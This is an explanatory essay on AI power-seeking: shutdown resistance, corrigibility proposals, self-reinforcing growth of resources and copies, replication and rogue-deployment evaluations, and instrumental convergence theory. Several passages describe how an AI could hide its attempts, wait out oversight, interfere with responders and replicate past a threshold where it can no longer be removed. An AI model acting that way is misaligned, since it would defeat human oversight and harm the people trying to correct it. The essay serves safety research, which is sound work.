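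One reason resistance to correction matters is that more capable systems may give fewer warnings of it, whether or not their goals have improved. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of successfully resisting shutdown, so it does better by accepting it. If the system wrongly puts its chance at 20%, it tries, probably fails, and alerts people. If it estimates the chance correctly, it waits. As systems get better at these estimates, people see fewer attempts, and they may conclude that the earlier attempts came from a lack of intelligence and that the problem has gone away.

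The period of clumsy attempts to gain power could also be short. Carlsmith points out that a system needs similar understanding to see the benefits of power and to see the downsides of getting caught. If a system develops both at about the same time, there may be few failed attempts to learn from, even if AI progress overall is gradual.

People might also respond badly to the warnings they do get. If developers penalize a system each time they catch it lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. Some companies or governments might continue despite the warnings because they consider the risk small or the rewards large. Carlsmith draws a comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions remained a problem decades later. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since harm from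 AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how long AI systems will be capable enough to try to resist correction but not to know when to wait. In experiments, some language models have already continued working after a shutdown notice, though Thorstad points to evidence that clearer instructions can remove much of this behavior.

### Agents that accept or seek shutdown

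In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described a system that would avoid these problems as "corrigible." It tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and it doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, and it keeps correction possible as it develops. If developers could reliably build such systems, a faulty goal would no longer give a system a reason to resist correction.

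Thornley's theorem about indifference assumes that an agent can rank any two options, so one way to avoid its conclusion is to build an agent that can't rank some pairs. The agent would have ordinary preferences between lives of the same length and no preference between a shorter life and a longer one. In the grid example, resisting leaves the system with 5 units instead of 10 if it shuts down, and 95 instead of 100 if it keeps running. Resisting is therefore worse in both cases for a system that compares only lives of the same length.

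Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents along these lines in small simulated worlds. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. They learned to choose between the game's possible lengths almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever length resulted.

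Thorstad thinks this training imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. An ordinary agent extends the game whenever that lets it collect more coins, but an agent trained in the new way does so only about half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand times as many. He compares the trained agent to a person who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes, forgetting that paying affects whether they go to jail. The lost performance matters for safety too, because developers may choose more useful systems that lack the protection.

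Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to shut down. People would get work from such a system by withholding shutdown until it finished its tasks, for example by keeping its off-button in a locked safe. If the system became able to open the safe by itself, it would press the button, so developing a dangerous ability would lead it to shut down.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that agents that seek shutdown are fairly safe but not very useful if they can shut down immediately. Soares and colleagues worried instead that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a relatively safe way to fail, because people can switch the system off, change its surroundings so that misbehaving is a worse way to get shut down than doing the work, and try again.

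They also say their proposal doesn't solve the treacherous turn. If training accidentally produced a system with some other goal, it could behave in the laboratory just like one that wanted to shut down. And a system that really did want to shut down might still resist being retrained to want something else, because without its present goal it would be less likely to shut down.

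## Does power that an AI system gains help it gain more?

If an AI system escaped correction but never gained more power, people could keep trying to stop it, and the harm would be limited by the power it already had. The case for singling out power-seeking assumes that such a system could use its power to get more. The 80,000 Hours scenario, in which copies of an AI system earn money, do research and make more copies, combines three feedback loops: more resources, more copies and better capabilities. Each loop could also run separately, and different things would stop each one.

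### Resources, copies and capabilities

In the resource loop, a system earns or steals money, buys computing power with it, and uses that computing power to get more money. If a server costs $20 a day to rent and the system earns $22 a day with it, the system can rent 10% more servers each day. If competition pushes earnings down to $19 per server, it has to rent fewer. Carlsmith notes that computing power may be in high demand in an economy that relies on AI, and that the factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars.

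In the copying loop, a system starts copies of itself, and those copies start more. Each copy needs hardware, so copying uses up resources unless the new copies can pay for or take the hardware they need. Copying also makes the system harder to stop, because people have to find and disable every copy. Carlsmith thinks copies might share information and coordinate much better than groups of people do. But copies also share the original's weaknesses. If the original is bad at hiding, its copies will be too, and a method that catches one may catch the rest.

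In the capability loop, a system uses its resources to build a better version of itself, which is then better at making further improvements. This loop could produce abilities that no number of copies of the original system would have. It is also the hardest loop to predict. Carlsmith points out that improvement takes computing power, data and trial and error, and that some trials may have to wait for results from the physical world. If the original system took enormous resources to train, a better one might take even more.

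Carlsmith also warns that a feedback loop can "just peter out". Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points to some measure of research ability, and each improvement leads to another that is half as large. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. If each improvement is instead 20% larger than the last, the total passes 250 after ten rounds. In both cases, every improvement leads to another, so the existence of a loop doesn't show that growth will be explosive.

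The loops can also make up for each other's weaknesses. A system that can't do laboratory work could pay people to do it, and one that can't earn much honestly might steal computing power. A system therefore needs at least one reliable way to turn what it has into more, but it doesn't need to be good at everything.

### Why growing errors are hard to learn from

Carlsmith's comparison of a power-seeking AI system to an escaped engineered virus depends on the system's power growing as an outbreak does. The damage from a plane crash has stopped by the time engineers investigate, but a virus keeps spreading while people study it. By the time they know how to contain the original outbreak, they may face a much larger one.

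The comparison affects how safe such a system should be before people use it. Carlsmith argues that a building that stores a virus capable of killing nearly everyone should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, even though a bridge doesn't have to. He finds the safety record of the most secure biological laboratories and nuclear facilities "very far from comforting". In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe the extreme case, in which people have to prevent the first existential catastrophe because they can't learn from it and do better next time.

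Many failures would end before the AI system gained much power. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. This is an ordinary error that people can learn from. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to remove. The size at which people can no longer stop a system depends on how fast it grows and how fast they can remove what it gains.

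### A threshold for correction

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how such a threshold could arise. A system controls R servers, and each day it adds a fraction g of that number while responders remove a fixed number c. The next day it has R + gR − c servers. The total grows if gR is larger than c, that is, if R is larger than c/g.

If g is 10% and c is 50, the threshold is 500 servers. A system with 400 gains 40 and loses 50 on the first day, so it ends with 390. A system with 600 gains 60 and loses 50, so it ends with 610. Each system's distance from the threshold then grows by 10% a day. On day 17 the first system loses its last server and the second passes 1,000. By day 60 the second has more than 30,000. The same effort by responders eliminates the first system but fails to stop the second from growing.

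The threshold makes early detection valuable. Suppose a system starts with 100 servers and grows by 10% a day until people find it:

- After two weeks it has about 380 servers, and responders who remove 50 a day can clear them all in 15 days.
- After three weeks it has about 740, and the same responders lose ground. They would have to remove more than 74 a day to make any progress, and each further week of delay nearly doubles that figure.

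If the 740 servers were not multiplying, removing 50 a day would clear them in 15 days. Starting late only delays the cleanup when the damage isn't growing, but when it is, a late start may mean that the same effort never succeeds.

This result depends on responders removing the same number of servers each day, however large the system becomes. If they remove a fixed share instead, the threshold disappears. The system then keeps growing only if its growth rate exceeds that share, whatever its size. The share could also rise with the system's size, because a larger operation is easier to find. Growth stays at 10% a day in the table.

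| Servers removed each day | Change from 400 | Change from 600 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10 | +10 | Below 500 it shrinks, above 500 it grows |
| 12% of the system's servers | −8 | −12 | It shrinks from any size |
| 8% of the system's servers | +8 | +12 | It grows from any size |
| 8% at 400, 10% at 500, 12% at 600 | +8 | −12 | It settles at about 500 |

In the last row, 500 servers is a ceiling instead of a threshold. The system does well while it is small, but growing beyond 500 leads to more servers being removed than it can replace.

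### What limits accumulation

The rate of removal is likely to be fixed when it depends on scarce experts. A team that can inspect only 50 machines a day will inspect 50 whether the system controls 400 machines or 4,000. Removal is closer to proportional when defenders can send an automatic repair to every affected machine. AI could help with this. Carlsmith expects a world with advanced AI systems to be much better at detecting and resisting them than the world of 2021 was, so a system's hacking skill has to be judged against the defenses of its own time.

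However, defenders need AI systems they can trust. If making a system safe also makes it less capable, careful defenders will have weaker tools than the system they are trying to stop. Carlsmith expects this to be a serious problem unless countries and companies coordinate, because those that take fewer precautions would have an advantage.

The ceiling in the table could come from visibility, since research and manufacturing can require large facilities that are difficult to hide. But a system might work through a shell company, pretend to be a person, or operate where few people are watching. It might eventually have enough human support to work in the open. Such a ceiling therefore lasts only as long as people can recognize what the system is doing and are willing to stop it.

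Diminishing returns would also help responders who are trying to take servers away from an AI system. Suppose the system grows by 10% a day until it has 1,000 servers, then runs out of easy opportunities and can add only 100 a day. It can still grow if responders remove 50 a day, but if they remove 110, it shrinks whatever its size. If it could keep growing by 10% a day without limit, it could outgrow any fixed number of daily removals once it was large enough.

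An AI system that is gaining power may also run into rivals, including AI systems with different goals, and companies and governments, which can combine the work of many people with the best available technology. Carlsmith points out that outperforming the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, doesn't imply outperforming the best human organizations. A very capable system may still lose to a coalition. Being better than humans is also far from being able to do anything that physics allows.

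Rivalry among AI systems doesn't necessarily protect people, though. Carlsmith compares our position with that of chimpanzees, who have very little power even though no single person or institution rules the world. If AI systems did most of the world's research and economic work, and none had goals that included human interests, people could lose power to them collectively even while the systems competed with each other. Some might also cooperate against people despite having different goals.

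Successful correction can also produce a feedback loop. After a serious incident, companies may recall products, governments may pass laws, and countries may agree to restrictions they would have rejected before. Carlsmith mentions that nuclear accidents contributed to cuts in nuclear power use in the United States and elsewhere. He thinks similar responses to AI incidents, along with better safety research, "could well be enough to avert catastrophe".

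These responses take time, so the speed of AI progress matters even if no single system improves itself. Rapid progress gives people less time to learn from each failure and makes a short lead over competitors a larger advantage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026, AISI said it was doubling "every few months" and that the pace was increasing. By the time a defense that takes 16 months to build is ready, models will be able to do tasks four times as long if the doubling time is eight months, and 16 times as long if it is four months. Better models can help defenders too, but only if defenders can put them to work as quickly as the systems they are defending against.

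### What tests have found about the necessary abilities

In 2024, METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. AISI uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test some of the abilities this would take, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks needed to use financial services. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

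The models did best at getting money and computing power. They were weaker at setting up copies on new machines and keeping access to those machines, which the copying loop depends on most. AISI judged that models at the time were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in order without anyone noticing.

A model must complete every step to replicate itself. If replication takes four independent steps and the model succeeds at each 60% of the time, it completes all four only about 13% of the time. It might do better by retrying failed steps, but each retry gives people another chance to notice. AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score on RepliBench wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in reality, or that it would try to without being asked.

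*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a later study for the nonprofit Palisade Research, combined the steps. The researchers instructed AI agents to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working AI model there. They counted a run as successful if the new model answered requests. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded in 33%.

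These rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting refusals as failures would lower its rate to about 15%. Refusals are evidence about a model's willingness to do the task, but only weak evidence about its ability.

The Claude and GPT models installed copies of Qwen, an openly available model, rather than of themselves, because they had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To replicate itself, Opus 4.6 would first have had to get its weights out of Anthropic's control, which the experiment didn't test. Qwen models did copy themselves, and a fairly small one that runs on a single high-end chip succeeded in 33% of runs.

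Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make more copies. They gave the small Qwen model one instruction on a machine in Canada. It set up a working copy in the United States, which set up another in Finland, which set up a third in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the last copy could still continue when the researchers stopped the experiment. In a larger set of trials with a bigger Qwen model, success rates were 9% for the second step in the chain and 6% for the third.

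Chains like this grow only if each copy makes more than one other copy, on average, before people remove it. A copy would need about 17 attempts just to replace itself at a 6% success rate, but only one or two at an 81% rate. The rise in success rates therefore matters a great deal, but so does the number of attempts defenders allow.

The researchers made those attempts unusually easy. Each target had a simple weakness and no further defenses, and the researchers chose the next target for each copy. They also supplied machines with chips powerful enough to run the model, which most servers don't have. The results show that AI agents can complete the whole copying loop under favorable conditions, but not how fast the number of copies would grow on the real internet. The researchers also didn't test whether copies could earn enough money to support themselves or build more capable successors.

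An AI agent running inside an AI company might not need to break into anything, because the company has already given it access to powerful computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust.

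According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. They could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and predicting what opponents would do. Unlike responders on the open internet, a company also controls the machines and can shut many of them down at once.

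METR had unusually good access for an outside evaluator, but the companies could leave the exercise without explaining why and could remove non-public information about themselves from the report. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Companies have since released models stronger than any in these tests, so the results are better evidence of a trend than of what AI systems can do now.

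### What agency adds to a feedback loop

Epidemics and bank runs also reinforce themselves. Each infected person can infect others, and each customer who withdraws money gives the rest a reason to withdraw theirs quickly. Neither requires anyone to want a disaster, and a pandemic can kill millions of people. A feedback loop alone therefore doesn't make AI power-seeking a special kind of danger.

Unlike these processes, an agent can plan around the things that limit its growth. In the model, g and c were fixed. A virus can evolve resistance to a treatment, but it doesn't work out who is developing the treatment and try to stop them, as an AI system might. If the system interfered with the responders so that they removed 30 servers a day instead of 50, the threshold would fall from 500 to 300. A system with 400 servers, which would have shrunk by 10 on the first day, would instead grow by 10.

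An agent can also change its methods when one stops working. If an AI system wants computers so that it can pursue its goal, it still wants them after people block one way of getting them, so it has a reason to look for another. Customers in a bank run, by contrast, aren't looking for ways to bring down the bank. A government can end the run by guaranteeing their deposits, because they then have no reason to rush to withdraw their money.

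An AI system can also choose when to grow, whereas a virus spreads whenever conditions allow, even if that alerts people to the outbreak. A system facing the ceiling in the table could stay well below 500 servers until people became less watchful. Carlsmith adds that disruption caused by other AI systems could give a waiting system its opportunity.

These advantages come from planning, and an agent can plan to spread without being misaligned. Air and colleagues also consider people who deliberately release AI agents that replicate, much as people already release self-spreading malware. Such an agent could adapt to defenses while doing exactly what its owner wanted. Self-reinforcement is therefore a reason to worry about any capable agent that seeks power, including one that faithfully serves a criminal or a government.

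Because an AI system is an agent, people can also try to bargain with it, which they can't do with a virus. Carlsmith considers cases in which a system has made so many copies of itself that people could destroy them all only by doing something extreme, such as shutting down the internet. People might then agree to share power with it, or confine it to a limited area. He doubts that such an arrangement would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase its power, and staying in the world would give it more chances to do so.

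## Can an AI system's behavior be predicted without knowing its goals?

Someone who didn't know that the grid system favored town A could still guess that the system would take an opportunity to get more computers, because computers help with almost any goal. The third reason for singling out power-seeking is that such predictions are possible, and several researchers have tried to formalize this idea mathematically.

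### From a chess robot to a general thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system can have a harmless goal and still behave harmfully. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's main example, from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that only wants to play chess. It has a reason to improve its own software, since a better algorithm helps in every later game. But a careless change might alter its goal, so it would first want to understand its own design and work out exactly what its goal is. It would want consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. The robot would also try to stay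 switched on and to acquire space, time, energy and matter.

Omohundro also expected such systems to protect the way they measure success. Suppose the robot keeps a count of its wins. If its goal is to win real games, it has a reason to keep the count accurate, because a false count would mislead it. But if its goal is a high count, it can raise the number without playing.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) later sorted the drives into four groups: self-protection, acquiring resources, using them efficiently, and self-improvement. He added that a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to make it like checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Its goal gives it no reason not to kill a person who keeps trying to unplug it. Omohundro proposed giving such systems cooperative goals and building laws and enforcement around them, as people do for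 each other.

Self-improvement's place on the list is disputed. Salib (2026) rejects it in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, and Omohundro himself saw that a system could lose its goal while improving itself.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned these ideas into the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. For example, people have no drive to file tax returns, but filing helps them avoid trouble that would interfere with many of their goals.

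Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, knowing that a system is highly intelligent reveals little about what it wants. It does suggest that the system will recognize good means to whatever it wants. He lists five goals that many agents would share:

- Self-preservation, as with the robot that can't fetch coffee once it is switched off.
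- Keeping its final goals, which is why the grid system would resist retraining.
- Better reasoning and more information, because they lead to better decisions.
- Better technology, because it gets more of what the agent wants from the same materials and energy.
- Resources, because almost any project uses them.

Bostrom thinks that keeping the same goal may matter more than survival for software. If a program can copy itself, losing one copy does little to hinder its goal, as long as the other copies have the same goal.

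Bostrom also describes many exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with good advisers may not need to be clever, and cleverness uses up resources. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He also doubts that agents have a general reason to remove inconsistencies in their beliefs that nobody is likely to exploit.

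Bostrom's thesis covers "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" but doesn't specify how wide those ranges are. We can't determine that from a list of example goals, because someone could have picked only the ones that fit.

### Counting goals in a simple world

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built an early mathematical model of Omohundro's argument, in which an agent divides its resources among separate regions of the world. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used a more general framework called a Markov decision process. It has four parts:

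- A finite set of states that the world can be in.
- A set of actions. The current state and the chosen action fix the probability of each possible next state.
- A reward function, which gives each state a number and plays the role of the agent's goal.
- A discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

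A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward. Turner and colleagues hold the world fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal most often.

In a simplified version of their example, an agent stands in a hallway with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. Another leads to a room with two places to stay, and the third leads to a room with three. The agent can move freely inside a room but can't return to the hallway.

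A very patient agent gets almost all its reward from the state where it ends up, so it heads for whichever of the six final states has the highest reward. If those states have the rewards 1 to 6 in some order, the shutdown state has the highest reward in 120 of the 720 possible orders.

| Exit | Final places | Share of orders in which it is best | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
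| Smaller room | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Larger room | 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Someone who knew nothing about the order could predict with five-to-one odds that the agent would avoid shutdown, because it can reach more outcomes if it stays on.

The last column uses Turner and colleagues' definition of power, which is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, they take the highest total reward that the agent could get starting from s, written V(s), and subtract R(s), the reward for being in s already. They average this over possible reward functions and rescale it so that it stays finite for very patient agents:

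Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

In the shutdown state, an agent gets the same reward r at every step, for a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2. A very patient agent entering the larger room gets the best of three such rewards, which is 3/4 on average.

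Power in this sense depends on which goals go into the average. If the only possible goal were to reach the shutdown state, that state would have the most power. So Turner and colleagues needed a definition of "most reward functions" that didn't depend on choosing some goals over others.

One way to define "most reward functions" is to start with any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. A claim that one action is better than another then holds for most reward functions if, for every starting function, the claim is true for at least as many of the shuffled versions as its opposite is.

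The larger room wins this count because it contains a copy of everything the smaller room offers. If a reward function makes the smaller room strictly better, we can swap the rewards of its two places and its doorway with those of two places and the doorway in the larger room. The larger room is then strictly better. Every reward function that favors the smaller room therefore has a partner that favors the larger one, so the smaller room can never have a majority.

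Turner and colleagues prove a general version for any discount rate, but it requires a strict match between the two parts of the environment. The conditions are easier to meet for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up where more long-run outcomes are possible and to avoid a shutdown state because it offers only one. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player about to meet a ghost can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going another way, so staying alive is better under most reward functions.

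### What the theorem assumes

"Most" can be a weak majority. An agent might dislike one of the six final places and like the other five equally. In five of the six shuffled versions, the disliked place is in one of the rooms, so shutdown is as good as anything else and the agent has no reason to avoid it. The theorem still holds, because the agent prefers leaving in the remaining version and doesn't prefer shutdown in any of them. But the theorem doesn't show that nearly every agent with this kind of goal would resist being shut down.

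The agent's patience also affects how often shutdown is best. An agent that cares only about its next step compares the shutdown state with the two doorways, so if the shuffling includes the doorways, shutdown is best for a third of the versions instead of a sixth.

The theorem also assumes that the agent behaves optimally and always knows what state the world is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained AI systems are rarely optimal and that most real tasks involve incomplete information. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the optimality assumption and showed that a much wider range of decision-makers have similar tendencies, if changing some parameter can redirect their choices toward different outcomes.

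Seeking power is not always the best way to reach a goal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The second action is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the higher-power state is a detour for most of them.

The biggest gap is between avoiding shutdown and taking control from people. The hallway example has no people in it, so the agent takes nothing from anyone by entering a room. Turner and colleagues conjecture but don't prove that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI would seek power.

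### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines what remains true with fewer assumptions. Turner and colleagues assume that an agent adds up rewards over time, while Tarsney's model allows the agent to have any preferences about final outcomes.

The agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls that set of probabilities a lottery. At any position in the tree, each plan the agent could follow from there gives it an available lottery. The agent's utility function scores each outcome from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses the available lottery with the highest expected utility.

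Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random from a probability distribution, about which he assumes only three things. First, swapping the utilities of any outcomes doesn't change the probability of a utility function, since an ignorant observer has no reason to think the agent favors one outcome over another. Second, no range of utility functions has zero probability. Third, the chance that the agent likes all outcomes equally is zero, because such an agent would have no goal.

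He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. Each concerns a choice between a more powerful position and a less powerful one, and each must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions:

- Weak convergence means that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other.
- Strict convergence means that it is more likely to choose the more powerful position.
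- Absolute convergence means that it chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

In Tarsney's sense, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He considers four ways to define "wider".

| The more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other position offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | Absolute |
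| A relabeled copy of the other position's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| A relabeled copy of the other position's lotteries, with room to improve on each in every direction | Strict |

Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C. One position lets an agent choose A or B, and another lets it choose any of the three. The second position includes every option in the first, so no agent does worse by choosing it, and an agent that likes C best does strictly better. If an agent's utilities are random, with no ties, and it flips a coin when both positions are equally good, it chooses the second position two thirds of the time.

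For the second row, suppose one position gives each outcome a fixed probability of 1/3. The other lets the agent raise any outcome it chooses to 1/2, with 1/4 for each of the rest. Every agent with a preference chooses the second position because it can make its favorite outcome more likely there. An agent that cares only about A would even accept up to a one-in-three chance of ending up with nothing to get there, because 2/3 × 1/2 equals the 1/3 it already has.

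Both of these definitions require the stronger position to include the weaker one's actual lotteries. The last two allow for relabeling, so that controlling one set of outcomes can count as more power than controlling a different set. Tarsney shows why this can fail to favor power:

| Option | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
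| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the labels A and B turns the lottery for going up into the first lottery for going down. Going down also offers a second lottery, so it counts as more powerful. But the second lottery only helps agents that prefer B to A, and they would have gone down anyway. Agents that prefer A go up, and a random agent is equally likely to go either way.

Requiring room for improvement in every direction restores a tendency toward power, but doesn't guarantee that every agent will seek it. Suppose one position gives A a 60% chance and B and C 20% each. A second position lets the agent raise A to 40%, B to 80% or C to 40%, but never A to 60%. With suitable probabilities for the remaining outcomes, the second position has the required room around a version of the first with A and B swapped. An agent that cares only about B or only about C chooses the second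 position, but one that cares only about A chooses the first.

These results support several items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, so survival usually keeps that option open. Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may improve an agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, although Tarsney considers this connection more tenuous.

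Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who has warned that some definitions of power make the claim that power is valuable true but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that even elementary results can be useful, and that his results show when agents would give something up or take risks to gain power. He also admits that real choices rarely match the first two definitions, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

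### Why no ranking by power predicts every choice

Since these definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked, one might hope for a better measure that ranks them all. Tarsney proves that no such measure can work. With five outcomes, his proof compares these two options:

- The agent can rule out one outcome of its choice. Each of the other four then has a probability of 1/4.
- The agent can make one outcome of its choice three times as likely as each of the rest. That outcome has a probability of 3/7, and each of the others has 1/7.

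An agent that dislikes one of five outcomes and likes the other four equally gives the disliked outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1. It chooses to rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1. Making a good outcome more likely would still leave a 1/7 chance of the bad one, for an expected utility of 6/7.

An agent that likes only one outcome gives it a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0. Ruling out one of the other outcomes raises the agent's expected utility to only 1/4. Making the outcome it likes more likely raises its expected utility to 3/7, so the agent chooses the second option.

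| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one outcome | 1 | 0.86 |
| Utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | 0.625 | 0.643 |
| Likes only one outcome | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Now suppose almost all possible agents dislike only one outcome, and each outcome is equally likely to be the disliked one. A random agent will almost certainly rule out one outcome. If almost all agents instead like only one outcome, a random agent will almost certainly favor one. Both distributions can meet Tarsney's three conditions as long as they give every other kind of agent some small probability.

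A complete ranking would have to put one option above the other or rank them as equal. Whichever option it put first, agents would prefer the other option under one of the two distributions. Ranking them as equal would predict that both choices are equally likely, which is wrong under both distributions.

A number that seems to measure power has the same problem. Tarsney considers averaging the highest probability that the agent can give to each possible set of outcomes. In the five-outcome case, this average is slightly higher for favoring an outcome (about 63%) than for ruling one out (about 62%), but an agent that dislikes only one outcome will still rule that outcome out.

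In this example, an observer would only need to know whether the agent is easy or hard to please to predict its choice. If the agent's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and its best has a utility of 1, it rules an outcome out when the average utility of the three in between is more than 5/9, and favors one when that average is less. The observer doesn't need to know which outcomes the agent likes, but an observer who knew nothing about its goals couldn't tell which side of 5/9 the average falls on.

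### When prediction works best

The problem disappears if one option offers absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent can then get its favorite outcome, so no other option is better for any of them. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes their value only slightly.

How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it could have otherwise. Suppose a failed attempt gives the agent its worst outcome, and its alternative is the better of the two options in the table. The agent that likes only one outcome would accept up to a 57% chance of failure, because its alternative is worth only 3/7. The agent with evenly spaced utilities would accept about 36%. The agent that dislikes only one outcome would accept no risk at all, because it can already avoid that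 outcome.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts the most about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It predicts less about systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't control everything, and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. In such a world, most choices are between different kinds of limited power, and which kind an agent prefers depends on its goals.

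Bostrom's strongest claims about acquiring resources concern a superintelligent agent that has no serious rivals and could easily keep expanding. An agent that starts late may find that its competitors have already taken the resources. Bostrom writes that when an agent isn't sure whether powerful rivals exist, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for acquiring resources in ways that people don't fully understand.

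This limits how much the third reason supports concern about today's AI systems. That reason applies most clearly to a future system that could realistically take over, the case that worries Carlsmith most. It is a much weaker basis for predicting what an AI agent will do inside a company that can shut it down.

### Aversion to power, and power that takes nothing from others

Tarsney's agents care only about outcomes. A real AI system might also dislike certain actions, including seeking power, strongly enough to refuse them even when power would help with its other goals. If that is possible, an observer can never rule out such an aversion, so no form of power can be absolutely convergent.

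Tarsney thinks the weaker forms of convergence might still hold. An observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so the two possibilities may cancel out. But he leaves a full treatment for later work, and the possibilities no longer cancel out once the observer knows that developers trained the system to avoid seeking power.

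Another gap is that an AI system could gain power without people losing any. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would defer to anything another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it.

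An AI system with a faulty goal is more likely to compete with people for power, because people who notice the fault will want something different. But a system could also gain more options without reducing anyone else's, for example through a better algorithm or a new source of energy. To predict harm, an observer would need to know both that power is useful to the system and that gaining it would leave others with less.

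Tarsney doesn't estimate how likely a random agent is to seek power when its chance of success is low and failure would be costly. Doing so would require a specific distribution of utilities and an estimate of the risks. But he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should make people very worried.

### What knowledge of training adds

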